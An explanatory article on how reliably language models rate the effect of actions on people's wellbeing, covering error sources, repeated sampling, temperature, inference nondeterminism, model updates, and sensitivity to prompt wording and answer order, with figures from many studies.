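# How reliable are language models' ratings of what actions do to people's wellbeing?

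## What a wellbeing rating is and what would make it reliable

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right action is the one with the best total effect on everyone's wellbeing. A machine that follows it must estimate how much each available action would help or harm each person. One way to do this is to ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, a question such as "On a scale from -10 to +10, how much does this action help or harm the people affected?" The model's numerical answer is a wellbeing rating.

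The machine then adds the ratings up. Suppose a manager can cancel a Saturday shift or keep it. The model rates cancelling at +5 for Ana, who wanted the day with her children, and at -3 for Ben, who needed the pay. It rates keeping the shift at 0 for both. Cancelling totals +2, so the machine cancels. Had the model put Ben's loss at -6, the total would have been -1 and the machine would have kept the shift. (The prompt above asks about everyone at once, which leaves the adding to the model. A machine that does its own adding has to ask once per person, and to multiply by a probability where the effect is uncertain.)

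Older programs left the estimates to a human user. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one such program, Jeremy. For each person, the user picked one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 to -2, and one of three likelihoods, scored 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two scores for each person and added up the results. Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines could follow utilitarianism at least as well as people, given the same data. A language model could also supply that data, as some newer systems already have it do.

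### Two tasks that are easy to confuse with this one

A wellbeing rating measures how much an action helps or harms people, while a moral rating measures how right or wrong the action is. The prompts for the two can look nearly identical, but the answers should differ. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), human raters gave moral ratings on a slider from -10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). A surgeon who makes an unforeseeable mistake does the patient great harm but little or no wrong, and a poisoner whose victim never drinks the tea does wrong without causing harm. If a model answers the moral question when asked about wellbeing, its rating will reflect blame as well as harm.

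Whether the model approves of utilitarianism also doesn't matter for this purpose. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured that approval. It gave 15 models the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use with people, and asked them to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, which means doing the most good no matter who benefits, even if it requires personal sacrifice. One example is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when donating it would help others a great deal. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, such as accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage if more people are saved.

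Most of the models agreed with the beneficence statements and rejected the harm statements. Gemini Pro 1.0 averaged 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm, while a sample of lay people averaged 3.65 and 3.31. Larger models tended to endorse beneficence less, and GPT-4's average of 3.64 was almost the same as the lay people's. Marraffini and colleagues got similar results when they tested nine of the models on 90 new statements, drafted by GPT-4 and vetted by three experts on utilitarianism. These models are all old now, but the questionnaire would have the same limitation with newer ones, because a model could disagree with every statement on it and still estimate quite accurately how much losing a job hurts someone.

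### Where the errors come from

It helps to split a rating into four parts:

rating = true effect + persistent error of the model + persistent error of the prompt + random error

A model's rating is like a bathroom scale's reading for a person who weighs 70 kg, where the 70 kg is the true effect. The scale always reads 2 kg heavy, which corresponds to the model's persistent error. The person always wears boots, which add another 1 kg. This corresponds to the prompt's persistent error, because it comes from how the measurement is taken. The reading also varies by about half a kilo from one weighing to the next, which is the random error. Averaging a hundred weighings removes the random error but leaves both persistent errors, so the result is about 73 kg.

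The same arithmetic applies to ratings. If the random error in one run has a standard deviation of s, the random error in the average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, so a spread of 2 points shrinks to half a point after 16 runs. More runs don't reduce errors that are the same in every run. If the true effect is -6, the model's error is +1 and the prompt's error is +1.5, the average moves toward -3.5 as runs are added. Averaging over several wordings of the prompt reduces the prompt's error to the extent that the wordings have errors in different directions, but it doesn't change the model's error.

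The Greatest Good Benchmark averages models' replies over several prompts to reduce prompt error. The original questionnaire labels only three of its seven points (1, 4 and 7), and Marraffini and colleagues found that the replies differed significantly across variations of the prompt. So they wrote six instructions that listed every option, some with the scale reversed. If a model tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement, this raises its score on the normal scale and lowers it on the reversed one, and the two effects cancel. They also ran each prompt ten times. Even so, they did not report 5 of the 30 averages (two per model) because the answers varied by more than a cut-off they had chosen by eye.

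A single prompt wording can hide large differences between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of moral dilemmas with several versions of each prompt. In one of them, the footbridge dilemma, pushing one person to their death would save several others. On versions that described the scenario, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the utilitarian reply 43 to 71 percent of the time, and the other models never did. The earlier study's single prompt had understated that gap by an order of magnitude, and running it more times would not have revealed the gap's true size.

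A model's persistent errors are harder to detect in a study that uses only that model. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found an example of such an error when it had models predict the life satisfaction of individual people in 64 countries and compared the predictions with those people's own answers in the World Values Survey. It traced part of the error to training text that comes disproportionately from high-income settings, so asking a model again would not correct that part.

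The equation treats a model's error as constant, like that of a bathroom scale that is off by the same 2 kg for everybody, but a model might overrate the harm of bereavement and underrate the harm of boredom. This matters because only a constant error cancels when a machine compares two actions that affect the same people. A wording may also raise one model's ratings and lower another's, which the equation's separate terms for model and prompt cannot represent. Finally, wellbeing has no standard unit, so a "true effect" of -6 has a meaning only once someone has fixed what -10 and +10 stand for.

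### Kinds of reliability

Psychologists have long had names for the checks that expose these errors, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies them to language models. Test-retest reliability is how closely answers match when the same question is repeated, so it measures only random error. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely answers match when the question is put in different but equivalent words or order, so it also measures error from the prompt. Passing both checks means little by itself, because a model that replied -5 to everything would pass them perfectly.

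A model is self-consistent if its answers to different types of question agree. A single rating scores one action by itself, while a pairwise comparison judges which of two outcomes is better. Suppose a model rates losing a job at -6 and breaking a leg at -4, but picks the broken leg as worse in a pairwise comparison. No utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for better outcomes, can reproduce both answers. A machine built on that model would make different decisions depending on which type of question its designer chose. This kind of inconsistency is plausible, since Lin cites personality tests in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

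Agreement is between two raters, either two models or a model and a person. It can reveal a model's persistent error only if the other rater doesn't share it, and models trained on much the same text may well share many errors.

A wellbeing rating is valid if it actually measures wellbeing. Lin discusses a strict version of validity, in which the attribute being measured must exist and changes in it must cause changes in the score. Here, the attribute is the wellbeing of the people the action affects. Changing the injury in a description from a broken finger to a broken spine should lower the rating, while changing only who was to blame should not affect it.

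A model's ratings can be highly repeatable and still differ from people's. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as made-up respondents. Its answers on life satisfaction had a test-retest coefficient of 0.926, where 1 is perfect. But the simulated respondents seem to have been far more predictable than real people. A regression accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the model's answers and only 22 percent of the variation in real people's. People answer less consistently, which explains some of the gap, but it would explain all of it only if their reliability were as low as 0.23.

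*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) separates studies that use a model as a tool from studies of the model itself. A wellbeing rating uses the model as a tool, so using one doesn't require showing that the model feels anything or cares about the people affected. A tool for coding or rating text has to match human coders or some accepted standard, and one meant for repeated use also needs test-retest and parallel-forms reliability. There is hardly any accepted standard for how an action affects a stranger's wellbeing, so human judgment has to serve as the standard.

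### Correlation and agreement

Studies often report a model's match with people as a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, regardless of their level or spread. Suppose people rate the benefits of four actions at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model rates them at 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each step of 2 in the human ratings goes with a step of 1 in the model's, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But the model's ratings are off by 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, an average of 1.5. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) also penalises differences in level and spread, and is about 0.66 for these ratings.

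The model's error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank the four actions, but it does matter to someone who adds up ratings across people. Suppose one option gives one person a benefit that human raters put at 8, and another gives two people benefits that they put at 2 and 4. Adding the human ratings puts the first option ahead by 8 to 6, but adding the model's ratings puts the second ahead by 11 to 8. The model compresses its ratings towards the top of the scale, which makes small benefits look large, so options that spread small benefits over many people come out ahead too often.

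People disagree with each other in the same way. Four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of language-model harms to disabled people, ranked the categories of harmful prompt almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Someone therefore has to decide whose ratings set the human level before a model can be matched to it.

A model's ratings can do well on both measures and still differ noticeably from experts' ratings. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten human experts rated the stress in 20 transcripts about veterans' transitions. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.955 with the experts' average and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.954, which are about as high as such figures get. The average miss was still 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Whether half a point matters depends on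 how close the competing actions are. Averaging raters also raises the ICC, which was 0.978 for the ten experts' pooled ratings and 0.817 for a single expert's. The single-rater kind of figure is more relevant to a machine that asks one model once.

### The related tasks

Few studies directly test language models' wellbeing ratings. Such a test would have a model score how much an action helps or harms someone, repeat and reword the question, and compare the scores with people's. Psychologists have run similar tests with human raters. In *Researcher-Rated "Snapshots" of Stress*, participants wrote three factual sentences about how the pandemic had changed each of 11 areas of their lives, leaving out how they felt about it. Two raters, who first had to match 80 percent of a set of reference answers, then scored every description from -4 to +4. For models, much of the evidence has to come from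 tasks that share only part of this design.

ImpactBench, from MIT Media Lab and partner institutions, is among the sets of tests closest to a wellbeing rating. A model judge (GPT-5.4-mini) reads conversations between an AI system and a simulated user and decides whether the system behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for the user. When the judge assessed the same conversations again, its agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was between 0.64 and 0.78. The correlation between different judges was 0.61. The verdicts are yes-or-no, so they don't measure the size of an effect. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the current release has over 800 metrics and adds review by human experts.

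Judgments of severity concern the size of a harm but leave out benefits. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed model judges four questions at a time and had them pick the one where a failure would have the gravest consequences and the one where it would have the mildest. They used these picks to fit a severity score for failure on each of 15,000 questions. In *SHARP* (2026), several models scored the severity of social harms in other models' output. The judges agreed moderately on the ordering, and their agreement varied with the pair of judges and the kind of harm.

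Ratings of feelings are also similar to wellbeing ratings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of images' pleasantness correlated at 0.89 with people's, although its ratings varied less across twenty runs than people's ratings vary from person to person. Unlike ratings of pleasantness or life satisfaction, which measure a level, a wellbeing rating estimates the change an action causes.

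Choices between outcomes are further from wellbeing ratings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the pairwise choices of seven models and predicted 94 percent of the choices it had held back. The models' preferences were therefore very regular, but they need not follow what is good for anybody. The utilitarianism section of ETHICS, a set of test questions used in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), is closer in content because the right answer is the more pleasant of two situations, but it doesn't measure how much more pleasant. Choices about whose life to save involve very large effects on wellbeing, but also considerations of fairness and duty. Stated prices have the advantage of a unit. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), for instance, calculates how much money a model would trade for travel time and compares the result with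 established human values, but this covers only a narrow sort of benefit.

Moral ratings and measures of utilitarian leaning are the most distant from wellbeing ratings. For example, in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a model scored how utilitarian arguments were, and its scores correlated at 0.58 with the average ratings of people recruited online. Such tasks can show how a model uses a numeric scale or responds to a change of wording, but they are poor evidence of whether it can tell a large harm from a small one.

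## Asking the same question twice

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. Before writing each one, the model computes a score for every possible next token. Software converts those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) identifies this draw as the clearest source of variation within the model's own text generation.

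Suppose a model has to rate how much a quieter flat would help a tenant, and its probabilities are 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8. The mean over many runs is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

0.2 × 1.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.49

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.7, and it measures the random error in a single run.

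An error of that size matters mostly when two actions are close. Suppose a second action has the reverse probabilities (0.3 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7, 0.2 for an 8), for a mean of 6.9. A machine that asks once about each action will give the second one the higher rating 24 percent of the time, and the two will tie 37 percent of the time. If the second action's ratings were all two points lower than the first's, it would never get the higher rating. Mistakes between close actions also do little harm, provided the model's long-run averages are about right.

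Reasoning models add another source of variation because they sample hundreds or thousands of tokens before giving a rating. Two runs can follow different reasoning and so assign different probabilities to a 6, a 7 and an 8.

### Temperature

Many services let the user set a temperature, which controls how random the draw is. The software divides every raw score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the tenant's probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09 before rescaling.

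| Temperature | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 65.8% | 23.7% | 7.13 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 41.5% | 32.2% | 7.06 | 0.76 |

Software can't divide by a temperature of zero, so at that setting it usually picks the most likely token. The tenant then gets a 7 every time. This makes the rating repeatable but loses information, because the actions with mean ratings of 7.1 and 6.9 both get a 7, no matter how many times the question is repeated.

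The loss can add up across many ratings. If 1,000 tenants each have the same probabilities, asking once per tenant at temperature 1 gives a total of about 7,100, with a standard deviation of 22, while temperature zero gives exactly 7,000 every time. If 7.1 is the better estimate for each tenant, temperature 1 gets closer to the right total. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can also make a run repeat exactly, but if the first draw happened to be an 8, it will be an 8 every time.

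A designer with access to the probabilities can calculate the 7.1 directly, without sampling a rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ratings of chatbot replies. Twelve models first rated replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. A single rating matched the most frequent one 70 to 80 percent of the time for the steadiest models, but only 40 to 50 percent for the least steady. Averages calculated from the probabilities generally picked the preferred of two replies at least as accurately as ordinary ratings did, with gains of up to 5 percentage points. The method failed completely with one model, which didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. It also suits reasoning models poorly, because the probabilities at the end reflect only the one line of reasoning before them.

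### Why temperature zero still varies

With no random draw, the same prompt should produce the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't. The underlying cause is floating-point arithmetic. A computer rounds each intermediate result, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The last digits of the raw scores for one person's prompt therefore depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues against the common explanation that the order changes when a model answers a prompt because a chip's parallel processors finish at unpredictable times.

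Such a tiny change alters the answer only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. But a long answer offers many chances for a near tie. Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without the fix.

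A bare number is only a token or two long, so a rating at temperature zero should rarely change unless two numbers are almost equally likely. Ratings that follow written reasoning are more likely to change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. Storing numbers at higher precision removed nearly all of that variation.

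### How often models repeat themselves

The closest test to a wellbeing rating is probably *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), in which a model read people's comments about an event and predicted how they had rated the experience. The model scored 11,020 sets of comments three times. Any two runs gave the same score 87 percent of the time and scores within one point of each other 99.9 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.992. A model rating wellbeing has less to go on, because it has to predict an effect from a description of an action, without the affected person's own account.

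Choices between serious harms can be fairly stable too. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, a very premature baby with severe brain bleeding could stay on a ventilator, as the parents wished, or receive comfort care only. Twelve models answered every dilemma ten times at temperature 1. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the dilemmas. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. In a separate check on three models, 3 percent of repeated answers differed from the model's usual choice.

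These were choices between two treatments, so the figures may overstate how steady the same models' ratings would be. As the example of the two actions showed, a model can rank two options the same way each time while its scores for both change. Chandak and colleagues also put the same cases to 25 physicians, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. The correlation between the physicians' disagreement on a case and a model's variability averaged about zero, so ten identical answers from a model don't show that the question is easy.

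Other tasks have produced much worse results. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models three times each on the same judgments of text quality, at a temperature of 0.6. It measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Correcting for chance matters because a judge that answers "fine" at random 95 percent of the time will agree with itself in about 90 percent of cases. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a version of DeepSeek-R1 0.63 and Qwen 3 0.79. When they judged which of two chatbots had done better, the scores fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 percent of the time.

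Newer models are more consistent when scoring on a scale, at least in one small study. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had models score each of 18 transcripts of simulated counselling three times. The reliability of a single run (intraclass correlation) was 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established psychological questionnaires. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fall within that range on the counselling transcripts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is above it. The comparison is a little unfair to people because they may take the second test weeks later in a different mood, while each run of a model starts from the same state.

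### Why the figures differ so much

The model and the task both matter, but so does the range of things it rates. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the model's long-run averages:

reliability = variance between actions / (variance between actions + random variance)

The random variance in the tenant example is 0.49. If the actions' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 1.4, their variance is 1.96 and the reliability is 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.49) = 0.80. If the actions are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the reliability falls to 0.50, even though each rating is just as noisy.

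*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of just 0.36 between runs when GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 research papers from their abstracts, even at a temperature of only 0.3. This may partly be because abstracts resemble each other far more than a delighted fan's comments resemble an angry one's. Girrbach and colleagues likewise point out that small inconsistencies matter more when scores cluster in a narrow range.

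A reliability figure from one set of actions doesn't apply to another. If a machine mostly chooses between similar options, such as two versions of a staff rota, its ratings will probably be less reliable than a test on actions ranging from a stubbed toe to a bereavement would suggest. The standard deviation of the random error is more useful for predicting errors in a sum of ratings, because it doesn't depend on which other actions were in the test.

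### Averaging runs

Averaging k independent runs divides the random variance by k and leaves the variance between actions alone. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average is

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.80 and four runs, it gives 3.2 / 3.4 = 0.94. Calculating from the variances gives the same answer, since 0.49 / 4 is about 0.12 and 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.12) is 0.94. For GPT-5.5's counselling scores, averaging three runs raises reliability from 0.85 to 0.94.

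Researchers also use the formula to work out how many ratings they need. *PainterBench* (2026) did this for human ratings of drawings. In an earlier data set, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing had a correlation of 0.39, which implies a reliability of 0.84 for the average of eight people's ratings. By the same formula, a model with a reliability of 0.80 needs three runs to reach 0.90, while the abstract ratings, with a reliability of 0.36, would need about 16.

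The formula assumes that each rating is equally reliable and equally correlated with the others. Repeated runs of one prompt fit this assumption well, but ratings from different models fit it less well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applied the formula to five judges from different companies and treated the result as an upper-bound estimate.

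More reliable ratings can also match people's judgments better, because random error limits how strongly one measure can correlate with another. If the other measure is perfectly reliable, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the first measure's reliability, so raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.94 raises that limit from 0.89 to 0.97. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs on the summaries, accuracy against human labels rose from 59.1 to 61.4 percent for Llama 3.1, from 69.8 to 72.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4 to 80.6 for Qwen 3.

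They also report that switching off the random draw, by setting the temperature to zero, lowers accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because the drops were between 0.2 and 0.7 points compared with an average single run, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A safer reading is that temperature zero lost the gain from voting without making a single run more accurate.

A designer can keep adding runs until the average is precise enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. Lin suggests continuing until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than, say, 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. Its half-width is about 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of one run and n is the number of runs. With s = 0.7, a margin of 0.2 takes 48 runs and a margin of 0.4 takes 12.

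The rule needs a minimum number of runs. In the tenant example, the first three runs will all give the same number 16 percent of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so the rule would end the runs there, quite possibly on a 6 or an 8. The runs also have to be independent. Each should start in a new session, so that the model can't see its earlier answer. The designer should also check that no software in between is storing replies, because getting the same stored reply every time would look like perfect reliability.

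### When the model changes

All of this assumes the same model answers each time, but companies may update the model behind a service without changing the service's name. Lin considers these silent updates a greater threat to reproducibility than rounding errors. Running a prompt 48 times in an afternoon doesn't guard against them, because every run uses the same version.

Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of an openly announced model change by giving the same 50 dilemmas to GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and to GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The newer model was more consistent, giving at least nine identical answers out of ten in 92 percent of the dilemmas, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5.2. But its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the 50. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since GPT-5.2's answers had been noticeably split on ten dilemmas. The reasons behind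 the choices also seem to have shifted. Estimates based on the recommendations show the weight on patients' autonomy roughly doubling and the weight on justice falling by more than half.

A machine that adds up ratings can go wrong if it compares scores from different versions of the model. Suppose an update raises every rating by half a point. If the machine rates all its options after the update and they affect the same people, the half-point cancels, as any constant error would. But if it rates one option before the update and another after it, the second option gains half a point for each person affected, or 500 points across 1,000 people.

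Researchers can keep using the same version of a model by requesting a dated snapshot, a fixed version with its own name, such as gpt-4-0125-preview. Lin recommends doing this through a programming interface, since chat websites typically don't let users choose a stable version. Snapshots can be withdrawn while machines built on them are still in use. When Chandak and colleagues tried to retest their 12 models with a different prompt, two were no longer available. Openly available models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

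If a change of version is unavoidable, the designer can have the old and new versions rate the same set of actions and compare the ratings action by action. Comparing only the overall averages could miss differences, because increases in some ratings can cancel out decreases in others.

### Repeating a wrong number

Using a fixed snapshot of a model or repeating the question doesn't remove the model's persistent errors. In the study of people's comments, two runs gave identical scores 87 percent of the time, but the predictions agreed with people's actual ratings only 67 percent of the time.

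The study of research papers shows the same limit. It counted every paper the model scored 6 or more as accepted, then compared these verdicts with the real decisions. Agreement, corrected for chance, stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, barely better than guessing, whether the study used one run per paper or averaged up to five. Averaging made the scores steadier, but they remained on the same side of the cut-off.

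## Changing the wording or the order

To check parallel-forms reliability, a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter and sees whether the rating moves.

Suppose a model rates the action "A landlord raises a tenant's rent by £200 a month." The rating should stay the same if the prompt says "increases" instead of "raises", ends with a question mark instead of a colon, or lists the points of the scale from high to low, because none of these changes affects the harm. The rating should change if £200 becomes £20, because the facts are then different.

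Some changes are harder to classify. "My landlord is raising my rent by £200 a month" describes the same event, but it also shows that the tenant is asking, which may be evidence of how much the increase hurts. Other changes alter the question. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could pick either side of a dilemma or one of two alternatives, and every model picked the alternatives more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict. That shift doesn't show that the models are unreliable, because the prompt asked for something different.

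### Rewording the description

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the way a story is told affects models' judgments of it. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose one of five verdicts on each post. A fifth model rewrote the posts, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites found that all of them kept the core conflict.

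Small edits to the posts, such as cutting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of the verdicts. The edits seem to have had a real but modest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva thought the flips looked like ordinary inconsistency, because the average model gave more than one verdict in three runs to 8.3 percent of the original posts. But when three runs split two to one, only one of them departs from the usual verdict, so a single run would do so on about 3 percent of posts without any edits.

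Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent of the verdicts. Some of those flips may be defensible, because a narrator's voice can reveal things that affect blame, such as remorse. The voice seems less likely to change how much the other person was hurt.

Rewrites changed a model's verdict most often in close cases, where the model was less consistent across repeated runs of the original post. Running the same post several times is therefore an easy check, since a wide spread in the results means the wording may matter too.

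Results from questionnaires are similar. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' answers to standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values with their answers to reworded versions, counting how many stayed exactly the same. A group of 150 people also answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as the people on all three tests. The clearest exceptions were two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, which fell below the human range on the racism test in every run.

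Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. Some of the remaining answers presumably changed at random, since each model ran at its default temperature.

### The order of the options

The same models did much worse when Jung and colleagues reversed the list of answers, so that it ran from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree". Although each number kept its meaning, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19 percent of the time on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B only 28 percent of the time on the racism test. Random choices among five options would match 20 percent of the time. These percentages treat a one-point shift the same as a four-point shift, so they don't show how far the ratings moved.

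Order also affects pairwise comparisons, including those made by newer models. Wasson, Song and colleagues (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026) showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The researchers used the models' probabilities for the two answers, so random sampling didn't affect the results. From these, they worked out how each model ranked the seven wrongs in a set.

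Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking in 26 of 30 sets (87 percent). In one set, Grok ranked the physical harm as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least bad in the other. This measure is strict, because a ranking of seven counts as changed even if two nearly tied neighbours trade places. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, giving the same ranking in both orders for three of its six sets. All five models answered without reasoning first.

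A simple formula explains why the order of two options matters most when the choice between them is close. Suppose the log-odds of choosing an option (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other option's) are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the language model's preference for that option and b is its bias towards the first position. If d = 1 and b = 2, the model chooses the option 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 27 percent when it comes second. If d = 5 and b is still 2, the figures are 99.9 and 95 percent.

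In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas. Changing the form of the question made little difference when a model clearly favoured one side, but the answers split widely when it was nearly undecided.

A fixed order can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. In an earlier study, models chose whom a self-driving car should spare, and certain kinds of people appeared more often under one label than the other. Oh and Demberg (2025) pointed out in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that a bias towards that label therefore looked like a preference for those people. When they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the preferences of Llama 2, a small and now very old model, reversed. A machine that always lists doing nothing first runs the same risk,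 because a bias towards the first option would look like evidence that acting does harm.

### Yes-or-no questions, ratings and open-ended answers

A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most models, unlike people, tended to answer no in moral dilemmas however the question was worded, so the models' decisions depended on the phrasing.

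Huang separated the causes of inconsistency in models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest inconsistency at 0.91, where 1 is the greatest possible pull. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a pull towards whichever answer came last accounted for 0.21. Switching reasoning on removed most of the inconsistency. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42.

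Ratings were much steadier. The same models rated how acceptable each course of action was under 24 combinations of wording, scale and labelling. Scores ran from -1 to +1, and their spread across equivalent versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, with a median of 0.14. On a scale from -10 to +10, the median spread would be 1.4 points, twice the random error in the example of the tenant and the quieter flat. These were moral ratings of well-known dilemmas, so wellbeing ratings of unfamiliar actions could vary more.

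Asking a model to state its decision in its own words avoids answer labels. Huang had two other models classify such answers, and the two agreed 99.3 percent of the time. The decisions matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

That procedure explicitly asked for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent models a post with no instructions, 55 percent of the verdicts differed from those given under the usual prompt. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. Part of the difference may come from how the replies were classified, since two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66 percent.

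*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human raters on scenarios in which governments restrict a right, for example by detaining suspects without charge. The models either rated their support for the restriction from 1 to 5 or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored on the same scale. No model's average differed significantly from people's when the models gave ratings, but nine models' averages did when they wrote paragraphs.

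The human data in this comparison are weak. Four graduate students rated 20 scenarios, and any two of them gave the same rating only 21 percent of the time. Their average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. They also used only the scale and wrote no paragraphs, so nobody knows how their paragraphs would have scored.

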